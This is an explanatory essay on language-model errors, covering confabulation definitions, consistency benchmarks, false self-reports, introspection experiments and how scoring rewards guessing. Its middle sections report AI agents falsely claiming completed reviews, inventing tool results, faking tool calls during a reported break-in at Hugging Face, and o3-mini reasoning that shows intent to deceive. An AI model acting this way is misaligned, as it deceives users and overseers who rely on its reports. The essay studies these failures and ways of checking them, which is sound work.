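In the first section's example, the model gave the obscure decision a probability of 0.40 of dating from 2009, 0.35 from 2011 and 0.25 from 2013. If the decision dates from 2009, a wrong answer is arbitrary but not persistent. If it dates from 2010, to which the model gave no probability, the error is arbitrary and, unless rewording the question helps, also persistent. If the model had instead put all its probability on 2009 and the correct year was 2010, the error would be persistent but not arbitrary.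 Describing these errors as "arbitrary" or "persistent" avoids the contradictions that come from calling them "confabulation".

Some errors fall outside both narrow definitions. For example, a model may give the same wrong answer whenever a question has its usual wording, but the right answer whenever it is paraphrased in a certain way. Semantic entropy would not flag this error, because repeating the question in the same words produces the same answer. Kim and colleagues would call it a semantic illusion rather than a confabulation. Farquhar and colleagues suggest extending their method to reworded questions, which would probably bring such errors into their class of confabulations.

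### Does the model know the answer?

Both narrow definitions are meant to identify what a model doesn't know. Farquhar and colleagues describe the errors they detect as "caused by a lack of LLM knowledge", and Li and Du read inconsistent answers as a sign that the model has no stable belief. Kim and colleagues draw almost the opposite conclusion when some of the answers are right. In their view, a correct answer without a hint shows that the knowledge was accessible all along, while an unbroken run of failures suggests that it is missing or inaccessible.

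Sotorasib is a hard case for both accounts. A model that alternates between G12C and G12D has evidently retained that the drug targets a mutant KRAS protein, and even the position of the mutation. It may also have a weak trace of the final letter, or it may be guessing between the candidates. Either way, "it knows" and "it doesn't know" are both too crude, because the model has most of the knowledge but is unreliable on the final letter, which a doctor needs.

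One correct answer is weak evidence of knowledge when there are few plausible answers. Suppose a model has narrowed a question down to six candidates and picks one at random each time. The chance of at least one success in ten tries is 1 − (5/6)¹⁰, or about 84%, so most questions answered this way would be labelled "semantic illusions". Guessing is a plausible explanation because the correct answers in the study were often infrequent. For the typical semantic illusion, Gemma 3 12B answered correctly on about 17% of the rewordings and Llama 3.1 8B on about 13%, roughly the rates expected from guessing among six and eight candidates, respectively.

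Kim and colleagues checked that their rewordings gave away no information about the answer, so hints can't explain the correct answers, but luck still could. They also accept that nobody can verify from outside whether a model truly has a piece of knowledge, and they use "accessible" only to mean that some tested condition produced the right answer. Their label is accurate in that sense, but it becomes misleading if a developer takes it to mean that the model has the answer stored and only needs better prompting.

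Inferring missing knowledge from persistent error has a different weakness. A model that repeats a popular myth on every run may have learned the myth very thoroughly. It lacks the correct information, but it has no gap that a clinician would recognize, just as a healthy person who repeats the myth has none. This is the only case in the table that Kim and colleagues count as confabulation and Farquhar and colleagues do not, and it fits the clinical concept worst. On this point, the older definition seems closer to what the word was meant to capture.

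### Inconsistency in the best models

The examples so far come from older or smaller models, so they don't show whether arbitrary errors disappear as models improve. The best recent evidence is *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google study of 18 recent models. Its 544 questions are easy for most people. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The researchers picked questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the scores don't measure how often models fail at easy questions in general.

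The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues estimated how often a model would answer all four variants in a family correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers out of 16. These five models averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. All five had a 100% chance of getting at least one of the 16 answers right.

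Part of that drop is arithmetic. A model with an independent 97% chance of success on each try would get all 16 right only about 61% of the time. The actual figure, 86%, is much higher, so the errors cluster on certain questions. Kelly and colleagues found that, averaged over all 18 models, roughly half the shortfall came from questions a model failed on all six runs, and the other half from questions it got right on only some runs. The 86% therefore reflects both recurring errors and errors that come and go.

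The results for single questions give a cleaner measure of inconsistency. For a model whose answers never varied between right and wrong, the chance of at least one correct answer in four tries would equal the chance of four correct answers in four:

| Model | At least one of four tries correct | All four tries correct | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.9% | 97.5% | 0.4 |
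| GPT-6.2 Sol | 98.4% | 95.8% | 2.6 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 97.9% | 95.6% | 2.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98.0% | 94.9% | 3.1 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 97.0% | 93.8% | 3.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.6% | 52.6% | 31.0 |

The leading models therefore show much less of this inconsistency than Flash-Lite, the weakest of the 18, but most still show some. GPT-6.2 Astra shows almost none. Almost all of its failures recur when it gets the same question again, although the scores do not show whether the wrong answer is the same each time. If other models develop in the same way, errors like the sotorasib one, where a right answer alternates with a wrong one, will make up a smaller share of all errors, at least on questions like these.

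However, calling the recurring failures confabulations in Kim and colleagues' sense would be a mistake, because Kelly and colleagues did not require their variants to keep the same answer. A variant may alter the picture, so success on one does not necessarily show that the model could have answered another. Small changes clearly affect performance. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which accounted for 78 failures in 108 runs. The other three variants together accounted for 11.

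The exam also shows that errors can vary without any gap in knowledge. About 73% of the wrong answers were mistakes of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging where an arrow points. If a model counts four mugs on one run and five on the next, its wrong answer is arbitrary in the sense that it depends on the random seed. But lack of knowledge explains the error poorly, because the model has the whole picture in its input and isn't missing any fact about the world.

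### Is the word worth keeping?

In *Confabulation*, Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024) collect the main arguments for the word. Smith and colleagues argued in 2023 that "confabulation", unlike "hallucination", does not suggest that a model has sensory experiences. Others consider it more neutral towards people with mental health disorders and think it better conveys the absence of malice. It also applies to healthy people, who often fill in the details of a story without meaning to deceive.

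The argument about perception is the best of these. A model does produce plausible material where it lacks the facts, and "confabulation" describes that fairly well. The argument about neutrality is weaker because confabulation is also a clinical symptom. The word also compares software to people, and Sui and colleagues call both "hallucination" and "confabulation" anthropomorphizing analogies from psychiatry.

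Sui and colleagues defend the behaviour as well as the word. They define confabulation as a "latent narrative impulse" to produce fuller and more coherent output, which yields plausible fiction when the model lacks details. They tested this with a classifier that estimates how likely a text is to be a story. Text with hallucinations scored higher than truthful text on all three datasets, though the gap was small on the third (0.62 vs 0.52, 0.66 vs 0.56 and 0.66 vs 0.64).

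The study shows that false text in these datasets is somewhat more story-like, but it gives little evidence that models fill gaps in their knowledge by telling stories. People wrote the responses in the dataset with the 0.62 average. In the dataset with the smallest difference, ChatGPT wrote the false answers for a benchmark, and Marín points out that text written under an instruction to be wrong carries traces of that instruction. Only the remaining dataset included ordinary model errors, from systems such as GPT-2, and it mixed them with human writing.

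Marín defines confabulation in yet another way. Software can represent each text as a point in a mathematical space, where texts with similar wording and subject matter lie close together. Marín calls an answer a confabulation if it lies outside the region of plausible answers to the question. An account of gene editing that describes protein folding would be a confabulation. Naming "Sydney" as the capital of Australia would not be, because "Sydney" lies about as close to the question as "Canberra" does. Marín classifies that answer as a factual error within the right frame. The other definitions give no reason to separate the two answers on that basis.

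Each of these definitions is reasonable for its purpose, but because they conflict, "confabulation" alone is a poor choice of word where the kind of error matters. Suppose a company sells a tool that "detects confabulations" by asking a model each question ten times and comparing the answers. The claim may be true as Farquhar and colleagues define the term. But a hospital that had read NIST's guidance would take it to cover every confident falsehood, including a wrong dose that the model gives all ten times, which the tool would miss. The hospital would better understand what it was buying if the company said the tool "detects answers that change from run to run".

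## Can a model give a false account of its own reasoning or actions?

Yes, a model can give a false account of how it reached an answer even when the answer is correct. Psychologists use "confabulation" for something similar in healthy people, who sometimes give sincere but false explanations of their own behaviour. It is less clear whether a model's false self-reports have the same causes. A model that misdescribes how it added two numbers may have no usable information about its own arithmetic, but an assistant that claims to have read a file it never opened usually has a record of its actions in its prompt.

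### How people explain their own choices

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which 52 shoppers each picked the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice. When asked directly whether position had mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

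They also recount an older experiment by Maier, who gave people a useful hint while they worked on a practical problem. Some had earlier seen a second hint, which Maier had shown to be useless. All of these people credited the useless hint with their solution and denied that the useful one had played any part.

Nisbett and Wilson argue that people often work out the reasons for their choices from general beliefs about what causes such choices, instead of observing their own thinking. Their explanations can then be right only when the real cause happens to be plausible. Their best evidence comes from readers of an excerpt from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*. Most said that one passage had increased the emotional impact, although deleting it made no detectable difference. Readers of the shortened version, when shown the passage afterwards, predicted almost exactly the effect that the others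 had reported. Since outsiders could guess the reports this well, the reports are not evidence that the first readers had special access to their own minds.

The studies have weaknesses, some of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and a shopper who knew that position mattered might deny it to avoid looking silly. Critics later argued that people do have access to some causes of their behaviour, and that researchers should ask when they do.

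The stockings study also can't show which shoppers were wrong about their reasons, because the effect appears only across the group. Johansson, Hall and colleagues avoided this problem in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005). They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

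Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% even counting those they mentioned afterwards. Their reasons for "choosing" the rejected face were as confident, detailed and emotional as their reasons for real choices. Some cited features that only the substituted face had, which can't have been why they chose the other one. Other reasons fit only the face originally chosen, so not every explanation was made up on the spot. For example, one participant mentioned the woman's smile when looking at a photograph of a different, solemn woman. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, repeated the trick with jam and tea, and shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps.

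### Correct answers with false explanations

Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older and smaller Anthropic model, correctly adds 36 and 59 to get 95. Measurements of its internal activity show two calculations running in parallel. One estimates the sum, and the other uses 6 + 9 to find that the last digit is 5. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead describes the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

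That method is valid and also gives 95, so checking the arithmetic would not expose the false explanation. The model probably learned to add and to explain addition separately. Training adjusted its internal numbers until it produced correct sums. Its explanations follow those that people have written, and nothing in training requires them to match how the model adds.

Newer models often write out a **chain of thought**, a passage of working, before the final answer. It is tempting to read this as a record of how the model reached the answer. Researchers test it much as Maier tested people, by planting a hint in the question that favours one of the answers. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint. The disclosure rate is

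runs that acknowledge the hint / runs in which the hint changed the answer.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reviews earlier studies of whether models disclose what influenced their answers. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that cues such as an expert's supposed answer swayed models, though the models' stated reasoning never mentioned the cues. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, disclosed such cues at rates of 25% and 39%, respectively.

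Young then tested 12 models with publicly available weights on 498 multiple-choice questions, using six kinds of hint. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. These rates depend partly on the grading method, since three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. But the best and worst models differ by about 50 points, so low disclosure doesn't seem inevitable in reasoning models.

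Readers who see only the final answer learn much less than those who also see the chain of thought. By a keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this gap as a sign that models suppress the acknowledgement. That is possible, but final answers may also omit it because they are usually short and leave out most of the working.

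A chain of thought that omits a hint is incomplete but not necessarily false. It becomes a false self-report if it presents something else as the deciding reason. The disclosure rate therefore doesn't directly measure how often self-reports are false. An explanation that mentions the hint may still be inaccurate elsewhere.

### Actions that never happened

When asked for the cosine of 23,423, Claude 3.5 Haiku produced an answer and a statement that it had used a calculator, though it had no calculator. False claims like this matter more when a model works as an **agent**, opening files and running commands over many steps, because the user often sees only the final report.

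Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, compared agents' reports with logs of their actions. They gave 12 models five review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service, with working tools and all the files needed. A file counted as opened if the agent had received even one line unique to it. Even so, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs.

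| What happened | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent opened every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Files left unopened, report claimed a complete review | 409 | 58.2% |
| Files left unopened, report did not mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Files left unopened, report admitted it | 152 | 76.8% |

More than half of the incomplete reviews (52.8%) falsely claimed to be complete. The reviews that admitted a gap missed the most defects, but they did warn the reader. Models also differed in how they misled readers. Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed completeness in 59% of its incomplete reviews and was never simply silent about a gap. Grok-4.6 made the false claim in under 10% of its incomplete reviews, but said nothing about the gap in 66%.

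These rates don't describe everyday use. Smyth and colleagues designed long, demanding tasks because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and several of the models now have successors. But the problem also occurs outside tests. Smyth and colleagues cite an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up about 23% of episodes of misaligned behaviour.

An agent can also call a tool, get an error, and report a made-up result. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) points out that common tests of tool use give an invented result and an honest report of failure the same score, because neither contains the right answer. A developer who looks only at those scores can't tell whether an agent tends to invent results or report the failure.

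### Can a model report its internal states?

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Anthropic researcher Lindsey (2026) argues that conversation alone can't show whether a model's self-description is genuine. Training data contains many examples of people describing their thoughts, so a model can produce a convincing description without examining its internal state. Lindsey therefore changed the model's internal state and checked whether its reports changed too.

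As a model processes text, it computes large sets of numbers called activations. Lindsey recorded the activations for a prompt in capital letters, subtracted those for a control prompt, and added the difference to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation. In that conversation, Lindsey asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 reported one and connected it with loudness or shouting before its own output gave any clue. Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time under the best settings. Lindsey cautions that other details in these reports, such as a description of the thought as "overly intense", may be embellishments.

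Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the one with the swapped photographs. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply where it made no sense. When asked about the word, the model called it an accident. But when Lindsey also added the activation pattern for "bread" earlier in the conversation, the model described the word as intended. Its account evidently drew on its earlier internal state, which Lindsey had altered.

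Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that such results show a model monitoring itself. They added a condition in which the prompt suggested a concept but the activations were unchanged. Four models with public weights often still reported an injection, even when told to distinguish the two cases. The models may therefore detect that something is unusual, but not that their activations have been changed. Singh and colleagues couldn't run this test on the Claude models in Lindsey's study, so it is unclear whether the objection applies to those models.

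They also re-examined experiments in which models predict labels that researchers calculated from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers given only the input text did as well as the models, so an outsider could match the self-report, as with the Updike readers.

Other recent results on whether models can report their internal states are mixed. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that models with public weights detect injected concepts at moderate rates, with no false alarms. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), one small model always gave the same answer when asked whether anything had changed, although its stated confidence tended to fall when something had. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) induced a "pain" state that changed a model's behaviour and was readable from its activations. When asked about the state, the model reported it almost no more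 often than in control trials, with a largest excess of 2.2 percentage points. After training, however, the model could name the state without error.

The groups may disagree partly because they chose different models and internal changes. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence that models have privileged access to their own states "mixed", which seems fair. Even the favourable results mostly concern narrow abilities, such as noticing an inserted concept or predicting one's own short answers. They don't show that a model can reliably explain how it reached a conclusion.

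### Missing access, imitation or deception

A model can give a false self-report because it has no access to the process it describes, because it imitates the way people explain themselves, or because it is deceiving the user. The first two causes often occur together. In the addition example, the model had no access to how it had added the numbers and wrongly reported the schoolbook method, imitating the way people explain addition.

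Missing access is a weaker explanation for false claims about actions because, as Smyth and colleagues note, the record that contradicts such a claim is already in the agent's context. But an agent that delegates work to other agents may see only their summaries, and Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 5 can repeat claims from those summaries without checking them.

A false statement that suits the model is deception only if the model has the information that it is false and produces it because it will mislead. Halstead and Westover describe requests that OpenAI's o3-mini could not carry out, including one to work through a piece of code exactly as written and give the result. The model sometimes claimed to have done such tasks when it had not, and its chain of thought frequently showed an intention to deceive. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* finds that such stated intentions are rare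 across models, and that self-serving falsehoods without them are more common.

A model can also give misleading reports without planning to mislead. If graders reward reports that look successful during training, the model may learn to claim success whether or not it did the work. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI explained o3's false claims about its actions this way. OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still claimed a complete review in 48.4% of the runs where their review was incomplete.

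The sentence "I reviewed every file" reads the same in all these cases, so telling them apart takes other evidence:

| Explanation | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Missing access | Changing the internal process changes the answer but not the explanation |
| Imitation | Someone who sees only the question and answer predicts the same explanation |
| Deception | The model reports accurately until a false report would earn a reward or avoid a penalty |

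A chain of thought that contains an explicit plan to mislead is good evidence of deception, because the model generates its final answer from that text. The absence of such a plan is much weaker evidence of honesty, since chains of thought often omit things that influenced the answer. Finding the truth in the activations isn't enough to show deception, because the "pain" state was also readable there and the model failed to report it with no apparent reason to hide it.

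In psychology, unlike a liar, a confabulator believes her own explanation. Whether a language model believes anything is disputed, so a more useful test for models is whether their false reports change with the incentives.

### Checking a self-report

Looking up facts does not test a claim about what a model did or how it reasoned. As with the lawyer's assistant, a user or auditor can confirm whether the model ran a search only from a log of its actions. To check a claim that an answer came from a particular document, they need the passages the software supplied to the model.

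The log has to be kept where the agent can't alter it. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, into an incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) describes one countermeasure, signed receipts for tool calls, which expose references to calls that never happened.

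Even a genuine log doesn't prove the agent did the work thoroughly. In 17.8% of runs in which agents opened every file, they read less than half the lines.

Tool logs don't record why a model preferred one answer to another. Researchers can sometimes measure the model's internal process, but most users can only change the supposed reason and run the model again. Suppose a recruitment tool rejects an applicant and cites lack of experience. The employer can add five years of experience to the application and see whether the result changes, then restore the original and change only the name. Each version needs several runs, because the answer may vary by chance. If changing the name changes the result and adding experience does not, the stated reason was false or at least incomplete.

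Apart from its effect on the user's trust, how much a false explanation matters depends on what the user needs it for. If Claude 3.5 Haiku misdescribes how it added 36 and 59, a user who only needs the sum loses nothing. But the description could badly mislead a user who wants to know which sums the model will get wrong, because the model's actual method, which combines a rough estimate with a last digit, can fail where carrying the 1 would not.

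## Why do models state false things instead of saying they do not know?

Developers usually train a language model in two stages, and both can lead it to give a false answer instead of saying it does not know. In **pretraining**, the model learns to imitate a body of text that mentions many facts only once or not at all. In **post-training**, developers make the model more useful, but they mostly judge the result by tests on which "I don't know" scores no points. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, gives this account. *Nature* published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). This account explains many false answers, but models also make errors that have little to do with missing knowledge.

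### Why imitation produces errors

Kalai and colleagues proved that a model that imitates text well must make certain errors, even if its training text contained none. They did this by relating writing to the task of sorting true statements from false ones. A model could avoid errors by always outputting "I don't know" or by only reciting its training documents, but it would then be a poor imitation of the way people write.

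Let *X* be a finite set of plausible texts, made up of valid texts *V* and errors *E*. Let *p* be the distribution of real text, which by assumption contains no errors, and *p̂* the distribution the model has learned. The model's error rate, err, is *p̂*(*E*), the probability that it generates an error.

The sorting task is called Is-It-Valid. Half of its items come from *p* and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random from *E*. Any language model can serve as a classifier for this task. A text counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of errors in the set, and as an error otherwise. The share of items that this classifier gets wrong is errᵢᵢᵥ. Corollary 1 of the 2025 paper (Theorem 1 in *Nature*) states that

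err ≥ 2 · errᵢᵢᵥ − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ.

The term |*V*|/|*E*| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ = |*p̂*(*A*) − *p*(*A*)|, measures miscalibration. Here *A* is the set of texts that the model gives a probability above 1/|*E*|, and δ is the gap between how often the model generates these texts and how often they occur in real text.

The factor of 2 comes from comparing the sorting task with text generation. Each error that the classifier accepts makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the sorting task, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|*E*|, more than twice as much. Valid texts that the classifier rejects appear in the sorting task at half their real frequency. A calibrated model must generate low-probability texts about as often as they really occur. It generates each valid one with a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, so all of them together account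 for at most |*V*|/|*E*|, and the rest of the low-probability texts it generates are errors.

For example, suppose *X* contains 365 statements that each give the same woman a different birthday, plus "I don't know". The true date and "I don't know" are valid, and the other 364 statements are errors. Real text always gives her true birthday, but the model's training sample never mentioned her, so the model spreads its probability evenly over the dates. Each date has a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all, including the true one. The true date makes up half of the sorting task, so rejecting it makes errᵢᵢᵥ 1/2. No text lies above the threshold, so δ is 0. The bound is therefore 1 − 2/364, or about 99.5%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or about 99.7%.

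If the model always abstains instead, it makes no errors, and the theorem still holds. The model outputs "I don't know" every time, but real text about this woman never does, so δ is 1. That makes the lower bound on the error rate negative, so the theorem allows a model with no errors.

### Facts that appear once

Researchers can use the facts that appear exactly once in a training set to estimate how many are missing, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species she has seen only once, about a fifth of her future sightings will be of species new to her. By the same logic, if 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training data, a **base model** (one that has had only pretraining) should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong.

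The exact result is a little weaker. Let sr be the number of questions whose answer appears exactly once, divided by the number *N* of training examples. Then, with a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|*E*_c| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ,

where min|*E*_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, 364 for birthdays. With sr at 20% and perfect calibration, the formula guarantees an error rate of only about 8% for a million training examples, but about 18% for a hundred million. The plain "at least 20%" is thus an approximation for large datasets. It can't be far off, because Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is close to sr.

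Models rarely get national capitals wrong, because these appear many times in training. But when Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Such arbitrary errors are what one would expect if the model had learned the form of a birthday but not the date. According to the *Nature* paper, an empirical study by Miao and Kearns largely supports the predicted link between facts seen once, calibration and hallucination.

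The theorem about rare facts assumes that the answers follow no pattern, that each answer can be written in only one way, and that questions come from the same distribution as the training data. Real training data breaks these assumptions, mostly in ways that would add errors. The most important assumption is that the model is calibrated. Pretraining pushes the calibration error, δ, towards zero because if raising or lowering the probability of all the likelier texts would improve the fit, training tends to do so. Post-training has different goals and can undo this calibration.

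We can therefore infer little about a finished chatbot from the bound. Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable, and describe a simple system that never hallucinates. It answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" to everything else. That system would be nearly useless as a chatbot, but it shows that the theorem describes a trade-off and doesn't make hallucination unavoidable.

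Counting rare facts also doesn't explain invented citations like *Harrow* very well. Authors, publishers and libraries mention most publications many times, so few should appear only once in the training data. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model is at fault here, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Letter counting is a clearer case of a poor model. Asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, even though the prompt contained the whole word. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, not letter by letter. Given the same word, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled it out in its chain of thought and correctly counted one D.

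### Why guessing pays

Post-training could remove many of these errors by making the model abstain on facts it has not learned. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring tests discourages this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else. A model with a 60% chance of being right averages 0.6 points by guessing and 0 by abstaining, and even a 1% chance makes guessing the higher-scoring choice.

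Now suppose the penalty for each error is three points. The same guess has an expected score of 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so abstaining is better. In general, if the penalty is *L* points and the chance of being right is *q*, guessing beats abstaining only when *q* − (1 − *q*)*L* is above zero, that is, when *q* exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*). This threshold is 50% for the one-point penalty in AA-Omniscience's net score, 75% for a three-point penalty, and 90% for a nine-point penalty.

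Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but its instructions may still favour guessing. An unhelpful reply can get 3 or 4 points, while a fair answer that contains hallucinations can get 5 or 6.

Two OpenAI models show how much this matters. Kalai and colleagues gave both the 4,326 factual questions of a test called SimpleQA:

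| Model and instructions | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, ordinary prompt | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, ordinary prompt | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told that only correct answers earn credit | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

With the ordinary prompt, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini, even though it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. It is the better choice only for the very few users for whom a wrong answer does less than about a twelfth as much harm as a right answer does good. GPT-5-mini matched and slightly exceeded o4-mini's accuracy only by guessing at almost everything.

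Evaluations influence hallucination through developers, who use scores to choose training data, methods and finished models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, accepts that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues illustrate the indirect effect with a simple precaution in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. It reduced GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a one-point penalty for errors, the same precaution raised the average score from 0.05 to 0.28.

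People's preferences can reinforce the habit. In post-training, developers often reward answers that human graders prefer, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that graders often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. Models that grade other models similarly tend to favor long answers, even when these contain errors.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for errors in the question itself, so that a model can adjust how often it guesses. Four leading models of the time abstained more often as the stated penalty rose. But without the answer-twice precaution, all four still scored below zero when the penalty was three or nine points, which is worse than if they had never answered. The models may have kept a habit of guessing from earlier training, or they may have been bad at estimating their own chance of being right. The experiment does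 not show which.

A model rewarded during training for stating its confidence accurately could achieve perfect calibration by giving only wrong answers, each with 0% confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that badly designed calibration rewards can reduce accuracy, mainly on harder questions, compared with training for accuracy alone.

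### Is scoring really the cause?

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, looked for more direct evidence that post-training encourages models to make things up. The study compared base and post-trained versions of the same open models on 900 questions about law, science and medicine. Some questions had a real but obscure source as the answer, and others had no correct source. The rate of fabricated citations was 4.8% before post-training and 56.7% after it. Asking for citations raised the rate sharply in the post-trained versions but not in the base models as a group, and had a larger effect than asking for a longer answer.

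Naboulsi's conclusion about the incentive account is only "possibly, but not proven", even though this looks like strong support for it. Under that account, fabrication should have risen most on the questions that most encouraged inventing a source, but it did not. Post-training also makes models follow instructions better, so a model may invent citations because the user asked for some. Settling the question would require changing the reward during training, which the experiment did not do.

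*Incentives or Ontology?* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025) raises a broader objection. It argues that hallucination follows from the design of the transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. On this view, a transformer continues patterns of text and has no internal representation of what it knows. Rewards can make it output "I don't know" more often, but it has no basis to determine when it should. The paper's evidence is a "Licensing Oracle", an external program that checks claims against a structured database and forces the model to abstain when a claim fails. In the paper's tests, this program prevented every false answer.

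The oracle shows that an external check can work where a database covers the facts. It doesn't show that only an external check can work, and GPT-5-mini's results count against that claim. With the ordinary prompt, about 43% of the answers it attempted were right. When it had to guess at nearly everything, it attempted a further 62% of the questions, but the share of all questions it got right rose by only about 6 percentage points, so roughly one in ten of the extra guesses was correct. With the ordinary prompt, then, it mostly abstained on questions it would have got wrong, which is hard to explain if it has no basis for choosing when to abstain.

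Wei Xing, a mathematician writing for *The Conversation*, accepts that incentives matter but doubts that better benchmarks will change them. Xing argues that users want confident answers, and that a system needs more computing power to work out how certain it is than to guess. This is a fair point about cheap consumer chatbots but less convincing for law or medicine, where a customer may pay for extra computing to avoid one bad citation.

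### How a familiar name can switch off a refusal

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found a more specific basis for declining to answer inside two small Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labelled a name "known" if the model got at least two facts about it right, and "unknown" if the model got every fact wrong. Then they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many separate signals, to look for signals that differed between known and unknown names.

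One signal was active almost only on known names, such as Michael Jordan and *12 Angry Men*, and another almost only on unknown ones, such as "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The same two signals worked for all four types of name, so they seem to track familiarity in general rather than knowledge of a particular subject such as basketball.

Ferrando and colleagues then changed the signals to see whether they affected the answers. When they strengthened the "unknown" signal in the 2B model, it refused almost every question about unfamiliar names and also one about a famous basketball player. Removing that signal made refusals much rarer. The unmodified model refused to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player, but with a stronger "known" signal it made up an answer. Effects in the 9B model and in Llama 3.1 8B were similar but weaker.

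Gemma 2 2B only partly matches the simplest version of this mechanism, in which a model refuses by default and recognizing a name suppresses the refusal. Without intervention, it refused only some questions about unfamiliar names, and strengthening the "known" signal reduced refusals only slightly on average. In this model, refusal seems to depend more on a strong sign that a name is unfamiliar than on the lack of a familiar name.

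The mechanism can fail when a model recognizes a name but lacks the fact requested. Its training data may contain a well-known judge's name thousands of times but never the title of her first published opinion. Because a question about that title contains a familiar name, the "unknown" signal is likely to stay inactive, and the model may produce a plausible title even though it would have refused to answer the same question about an unfamiliar judge. This is an inference from the experiments, which compared whole names and did not test single missing facts about famous people.

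The results also weaken Ackermann and Emanuilov's claim that transformers have no internal representation of what they know. Ferrando and colleagues found the signals in the base model, before post-training, and the same signals controlled refusals in the finished chat model. Post-training appears to have repurposed existing signals. Even if these signals reflect only how often a name occurs in text, they give the model some basis for abstaining, which Ackermann and Emanuilov deny.

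### When missing knowledge is not the problem

Some errors occur because large training sets contain misconceptions and conspiracy theories, which base models can learn and reproduce. Kalai and colleagues note that post-training reduces some of these errors. Any that remain may well be persistent.

Supplying a source doesn't guarantee a faithful answer either. Naboulsi cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues in which commercial legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, even though they searched a database of cases before answering. Such a tool can fail because the search returns the wrong case or because the model misreads the right one. The overall rate doesn't show how often each happens, and the remedies differ, since a better search engine won't stop a model from misreading the right case.

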